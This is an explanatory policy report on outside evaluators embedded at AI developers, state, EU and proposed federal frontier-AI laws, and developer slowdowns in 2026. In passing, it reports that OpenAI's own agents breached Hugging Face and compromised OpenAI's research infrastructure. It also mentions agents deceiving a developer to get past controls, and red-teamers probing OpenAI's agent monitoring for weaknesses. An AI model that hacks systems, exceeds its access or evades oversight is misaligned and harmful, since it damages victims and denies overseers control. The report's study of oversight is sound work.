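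The investigation gave the public a much fuller account than it would have had otherwise, and OpenAI provided more data because the investigators complained that some was missing. But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine, and they knew other companies would be watching how they treated OpenAI. METR says that in October, one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. That work covered part of what the August investigation had left out.

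### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The incident helped persuade Amodei that the industry needed outsiders with deeper and more lasting access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He called this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

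Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to use several organisations with different expertise and give them full editorial control. They also said a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They asked evaluators to disclose their methods and the limits of their access.

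Control over publication soon became an issue in the negotiations. According to two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, although Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies worried that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

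Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Reuters saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The contract supports the claim that the companies already had considerable power over publication, but it does not show what they demanded in October.

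Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR on October 15. According to Reuters, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

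| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access and freedom afterwards.

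Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This gives METR more freedom than it had in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. METR (2026) had done similar work in March, when it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers could then learn whether an outsider who had seen the missing passages thought the redactions were justified.

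METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Not seeing the architecture could matter for safety. If a model had a design like Astra's, which experts feared could lead to unreadable reasoning, evaluators would have to infer the problem from its behaviour.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. It said it was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Several safety researchers replied that the terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

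Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly may therefore avoid them, although they could be among the safest people to tell.

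OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. The evaluators can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he thinks the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention that earlier pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord of September, which calls for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work.

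Musk, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella also publicly backed embedded evaluation, according to the evaluators' September letter. Their companies had apparently not announced similar arrangements by late November.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The best evidence on how independence affects auditors' honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required some polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

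Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check their accuracy, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

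Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

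The experiment introduced random assignment and repeat measurements along with a new source of pay, so it does not show that changing the source of pay would be enough by itself. Gujarat's auditors also had a numerical limit to compare their readings with, and a regulator could punish the plant. An AI evaluator has to make broader judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring is good enough. Those judgements are harder for a second evaluator to check than a pollution reading.

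| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funding |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks |

METR avoids one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors because it does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Companies do give it free access to their models, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". No law requires Anthropic to keep working with METR, so METR could lose its access much as an auditor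 in Gujarat could lose a client.

Faculty's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to Gujarat's old system. Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, which appears to break the condition in the evaluators' letter against other significant business with a developer. An unfavourable report could hurt Accenture's other work, though this does not prove that Faculty will soften its findings.

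Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Those inspectors have much stronger powers. The law entitles them to see a bank's records, the bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and their agency can order changes. Many banks pay fees for supervision, but this does not create the same dependence, because a bank can't withhold the fees from an inspector it dislikes. METR has an advantage in publishing, however, because bank regulators keep most inspection findings confidential.

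Even supervisors with strong powers can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review found that its staff had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems quickly. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic but has no comparable authority to demand changes.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with banks also shows how small METR's team is. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he says that six people who receive as much internal material as employees will spend most of their time keeping up and will leave some of it unreviewed. Large banks, by contrast, have teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, is more enthusiastic and calls the agreement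 the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both can be right, since the agreement gives evaluators much better access than they had before, but the team is still too small to examine everything Anthropic does.

A small team of evaluators can be more effective if it chooses narrow questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. If a company claims that it monitors every internal agent, for instance, evaluators can look for agents it misses. They could test a few such claims thoroughly and say which ones they did not test. Apollo warns that evaluators will still achieve little if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

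The evaluators will also still need help from the people they assess. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outsiders can complement a company's internal safety teams but cannot replace them, because those teams know its systems far better. The Forum represents developers, but the Hugging Face investigation supports its point. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to understand how OpenAI had assembled the data they were analysing.

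### What the companies need to protect

Some of the information evaluators want to see would be very valuable to a rival. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable in bulk from ideas that a person can memorise. A developer can protect its training data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much anyone can copy. But an evaluator can learn a new training method in a short conversation, and a confidentiality agreement may then be the only protection. Apollo notes that other industries accept this risk. Financial auditors see unpublished results, and chip factories handle designs from competing customers.

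Evaluators can leak secrets without meaning to. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. As METR gains deeper access to several developers, it will become a more attractive target, and a theft could expose more than one company.

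Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would reduce that danger but make comparisons harder. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can notice when one has a safeguard that the other lacks. Apollo also expects evaluators to build expertise by studying several developers' training, which a strict ban would prevent. Developers could take smaller risks at first by letting evaluators examine an old training run, or only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

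The hardest cases arise when the same information would help both a competitor and a reader trying to judge the danger. METR and Redwood identified the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI then redacted some details of how it had trained and used that model, citing intellectual property. The investigators could note the redaction in their report, but they could not tell readers whether the missing details helped explain the model's behavior.

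## Legislators, regulators and courts

Lawmakers can act without a developer's consent, which embedded evaluators need. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have imposed duties on developers of the most powerful AI models.

Legislators, regulators and courts have five main tools. From weakest to strongest, they can make a developer disclose information, hold it to its own safety framework, require independent audits, let officials block a model, and make the developer pay for harm. This ranking is rough because liability, for example, has no fixed limit but usually matters only after someone has been harmed.

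### Duties to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which contains the full text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

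Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. It can put all this in its system card. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

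The public won't see those summaries or the reports of safety incidents, because SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law. Instead, the office must produce an anonymised overview of incidents each year, starting in January 2027.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model or a theft of model weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries. Unless it did more than $1 billion in damage, it would count only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

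New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same thresholds as California's SB 53 and similar duties, but it shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's warning to Services Australia about the Medicare breach would have missed both states' deadlines if the breach had qualified. But SB 53 would not have helped the agency much, because it requires developers to report incidents to public authorities in California rather than to the victim.

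### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 also turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards and protects unreleased model weights.

A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks a framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a false statement the law forbids, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

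SB 53 lets a company write its own framework and later weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because the law doesn't specify what companies must promise in their frameworks.

A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the document that is legally enforceable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and a different one "for real". An innocent explanation is that lawyers prefer precise duties that staff can reliably meet. Either way, a promise left out of the compliance document may be no easier to enforce than it was before SB 53.

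An early dispute over California's SB 53 shows how much can depend on the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. By early December, California had apparently not fined any frontier developer under the law.

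### Compulsory audits

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits follow in January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

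Each year, a large developer will have to hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

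The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. A company with a lax framework could pass, because the auditor doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe.

The developer will also choose and pay the auditor, who therefore has the same reason to be lenient as auditors had under Gujarat's old system. The law does not provide for a second inspector to repeat the work. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. A shortage could weaken the pressure on auditors to please developers, since a good auditor would easily find other clients.

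Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York.

### The power to block a model

The European Union can order a developer to take a model off the market. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

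These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that breaks the rules or refuses such a demand can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

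The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a developer keeps for internal use in the United States. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer in the first four months.

| Law | Start date | Models covered | Strongest tool | Maximum fine |
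|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Duty to follow a published framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Duty to follow a published framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
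| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

### Whether the fines deter

For a company with $65 billion in yearly sales, which is close to Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.0015% of sales. The EU's 3% fine would be $1.95 billion. To collect as much, California would have to prove 1,950 separate violations and win the maximum for each.

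A fine deters a company that cares only about money if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company earns an extra $50 million, about seven hours of sales, by launching a model before finishing the safeguards its framework requires. A single California fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if it saw more than a 2.6% chance of paying.

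The EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to keep a fine proportionate to the offence. A company that expects years of appeals will also give less weight to a possible fine. Even so, the EU maximum rises with a company's turnover, while California's is fixed and matters less as a company grows.

Small fines can still deter violations through publicity, as they did in Johnson's study of workplace safety. In California, an official finding that a developer broke its own safety framework may deter more than the fine itself, because it would give reporters, recruits and investors much firmer evidence than an accusation.

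### What lawsuits can reach

A person who suffers harm can sue under ordinary liability law without waiting for a new statute. In a negligence case, they must typically show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty and that this failure caused their injury. A lawsuit can cost a company far more than a state fine. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine under SB 53, although the case concerned copyright rather than safety.

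Lawsuits can also reveal information. Before a trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Families who have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT could use this process to learn what the company knew. But a company can often keep the material private by settling.

Courts are much less useful before any harm occurs. An American federal court will normally hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or will imminently suffer one. Someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may struggle to show such an injury, because the fear is not particular to them. That rule could be an obstacle to suits like the one against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which, according to a headline in Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), seeks to halt AI development.

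Liability is also weakest as a deterrent to the largest harms. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth before it goes bankrupt, so its owners have reason to treat the disaster as a tenth as costly as it is. If the disaster also destroys the courts, no one can make the company pay even that.

It is also hard to prove who was at fault. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can blame the criminal. When an agent breaks into a company without being told to, no person may have intended the crime, and the main US anti-hacking law deals with people who intentionally enter a system without permission. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would fill this gap, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, by letting victims sue the developers and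 operators of AI agents over hacking.

The EU has made it easier to claim compensation for some harms caused by software. Under a revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

Amodei wants existing liability law to continue alongside new regulation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that a company should pay for harm when it fails to take reasonable care, even if it obeyed safety regulations. He also argues that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The case of the bankrupt company supports them, because liability has no effect on damage beyond what a company could pay.

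### The federal position in December 2026

No US federal law sets safety rules for frontier models. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary government review of new models. In September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with him, which calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

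Government inquiries put more immediate pressure on companies. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios had reported earlier that month that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Neither inquiry had produced a publicly known penalty by early December, but inquiries can force companies to hand over records. Democrats will control far more of them when they take over Congress in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other things.

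The executive branch has also pressed developers in opposite directions. In June 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos, a family of models with unusual hacking skills. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the first of them had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Earlier that year, the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

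The Mythos restriction limited the use of a dangerous model, while the Pentagon punished a company for limits it had placed on its own model. A developer would learn from these cases that it can lose government business for being cautious and face restrictions for not being cautious enough. Without a law defining which conduct the government will punish, developers would find it hard to plan for either outcome.

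### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It was still in committee in the autumn and, like the whistleblower bill, will lapse in January unless it passes.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty:

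- All frontier developers would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers would also follow a published framework and undergo annual audits. These are companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.
- Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed evaluator to assess their safety continuously. The thresholds for this level are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

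The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, because it includes a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face breach would be much more likely to qualify under it.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through these orders.

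Defying an order could bring a fine of $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. For the company with $65 billion in sales, 195 days of fines at that rate would equal the EU's maximum fine. Other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

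Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including 11 Republicans. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, predicts that Trump's administration will veto anything Congress passes and thinks a bipartisan override is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

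### Pre-emption of state laws

The hardest question in Congress may be pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed pre-emption for three years in a June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

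Trump's administration has tried to weaken state laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

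Pressure from lawsuits can work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker version in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. EPIC said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

Matt Schruers, who runs a technology industry association, wants a single national standard, as Leading the Future does. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that states could define AI products differently and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. His example was online child safety, where some laws require services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so.

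The argument is weaker for frontier safety, partly because small businesses don't train frontier models. The three state laws also share the same thresholds, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Illinois lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules that the state accepts, and California does the same for incident reporting.

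Opponents of pre-emption disagree about which powers states should keep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But he objects to freezing state rules, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". Mowshowitz takes almost the opposite view, seeing room for a national rule on deepfakes and child safety but wanting states to remain free to act on frontier models. A catastrophe would cross state borders, which supports leaving that risk to the federal government, but so far only states have passed binding rules on frontier safety.

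A compromise called floor pre-emption would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to do this and adding disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly a floor. Someone would still have to decide when a state law is more protective. For instance, a state law that required faster but less detailed incident reports would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

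### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. They go well beyond anything in force in the United States:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
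3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to host them, on roughly employee-like terms.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve future frontier models.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The fourth principle is the newest. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Amodei suggests starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, with an exemption for safety work.

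Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. To see why, suppose each model helps build the next, and work on a new generation starts only when the wait is over. The table shows how many generations a company could then produce in a year.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
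| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

The 90-day wait cuts the pace by about a third when a generation takes 180 days to build, and by about three-quarters when AI has shortened the work to 30 days. It therefore has the most effect when the danger of a runaway loop is greatest. Anthropic's 14 days have little effect when a generation takes 180 days.

The effect would be smaller in practice, because a company could continue its research with older models during the wait. Officials would also have to define when a model is "significantly" more capable. An exemption for safety work could also allow capability gains, since a better method of training a model to be honest may also make it more useful. Breaches would happen inside the company, so regulators would have trouble finding them without embedded evaluators or whistleblowers.

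The fifth principle is the least developed. SB 53 measures a model by the computing power used to train it, but a limit on the pace of the whole industry would need an agreed measure of capability. METR's best-known measure is already unreliable for the strongest models.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of helping established companies shut out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that if rules suit only developers that can afford large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and "close the club behind them".

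The charge that regulation favors established AI companies is plausible. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, hosts evaluators and has a waiting period, so a law requiring these practices would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. Established companies also know the officials and have helped shape the laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

Revenue and spending thresholds partly address the concern that regulation makes it harder for smaller companies to compete. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and companies with $500 million or less in revenue are exempt from most of SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup would not face audits until it had spent $1 billion on AI development. An annual audit would cost little by comparison, and the price of computing power is a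 far greater barrier to entry.

Rules that allow officials to block a model are more likely to protect incumbents. A newcomer with one model could go bankrupt while it waits for approval, whereas an established company can keep earning money from its existing products. The speed limit could instead help followers if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, because a follower could keep using its own best model to catch up while the leader's newest model is delayed.

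Anthropic's financial interest in a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good for the public. Le Pogam's objection is most useful as a reason to check particular clauses. A threshold based on company size protects newcomers, but requiring every developer to get a licence before training would not.

### Can officials apply them?

Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut down AI. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei asked in June for safeguards against political favouritism and in November for a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

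Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, which can make regulation burdensome and ineffective. He also notes that people may not understand a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons, he supported only transparency laws until 2025. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to fly.

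AI regulators lack the decades of accident data and the agreed tests that aviation regulators have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposal by OpenAI, found that the proposal spelled out pre-emption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the rest of the plan relied on, most of which did not yet exist.

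Governments that lack technical skills can hire or license people who have them. Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act would both let private organisations do the technical assessment under official supervision, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models with its own staff. However, there are few highly experienced evaluators, and developers can pay them much more than governments can. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal watchdog to report each year on whether the licensed evaluators remained independent of the industry.

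Officials need little technical knowledge to check whether a company published a report on time, but a great deal to decide whether to stop a training run. Mowshowitz doubts that even a requirement to write risk reports would have "teeth", because a company could satisfy the law with a document that reveals little.

Even skilled officials could deliberately misuse the power to block models. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that an administration could use that power against a company that had defied it on something else. The time limits, hearings and court review in the FRONTIER Act would make such misuse harder, but they would also give a developer more ways to delay an order when the danger was real. The secretary could still issue a provisional order without notice if the risk was too urgent to wait.

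## What led companies to slow down in 2026

No American law in force in 2026 clearly allowed officials to halt the training of a frontier model on safety grounds. Several developers slowed down anyway, and their decisions are the most direct evidence of whether outside pressure changes what companies do. The evidence is strongest where the pressure came before the decision and the company did not have enough reason of its own to slow down.

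### From Mythos to the summer pauses

Anthropic's delay of Mythos, its model with unusual hacking skills, was the longest known delay of the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. In April, Anthropic described the model as too dangerous for the public. In June, it released a safer version, which one of its product managers called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic kept selling its other models in the meantime. The government did not restrict Mythos until June, so the restriction cannot explain the original decision, and there is no sign that campaigners or reporters prompted it.

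OpenAI's first known slowdown of the year also began inside the company. It had given some staff access to a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It described this on July 20 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

That same day, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training workloads after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It had just traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored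 a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

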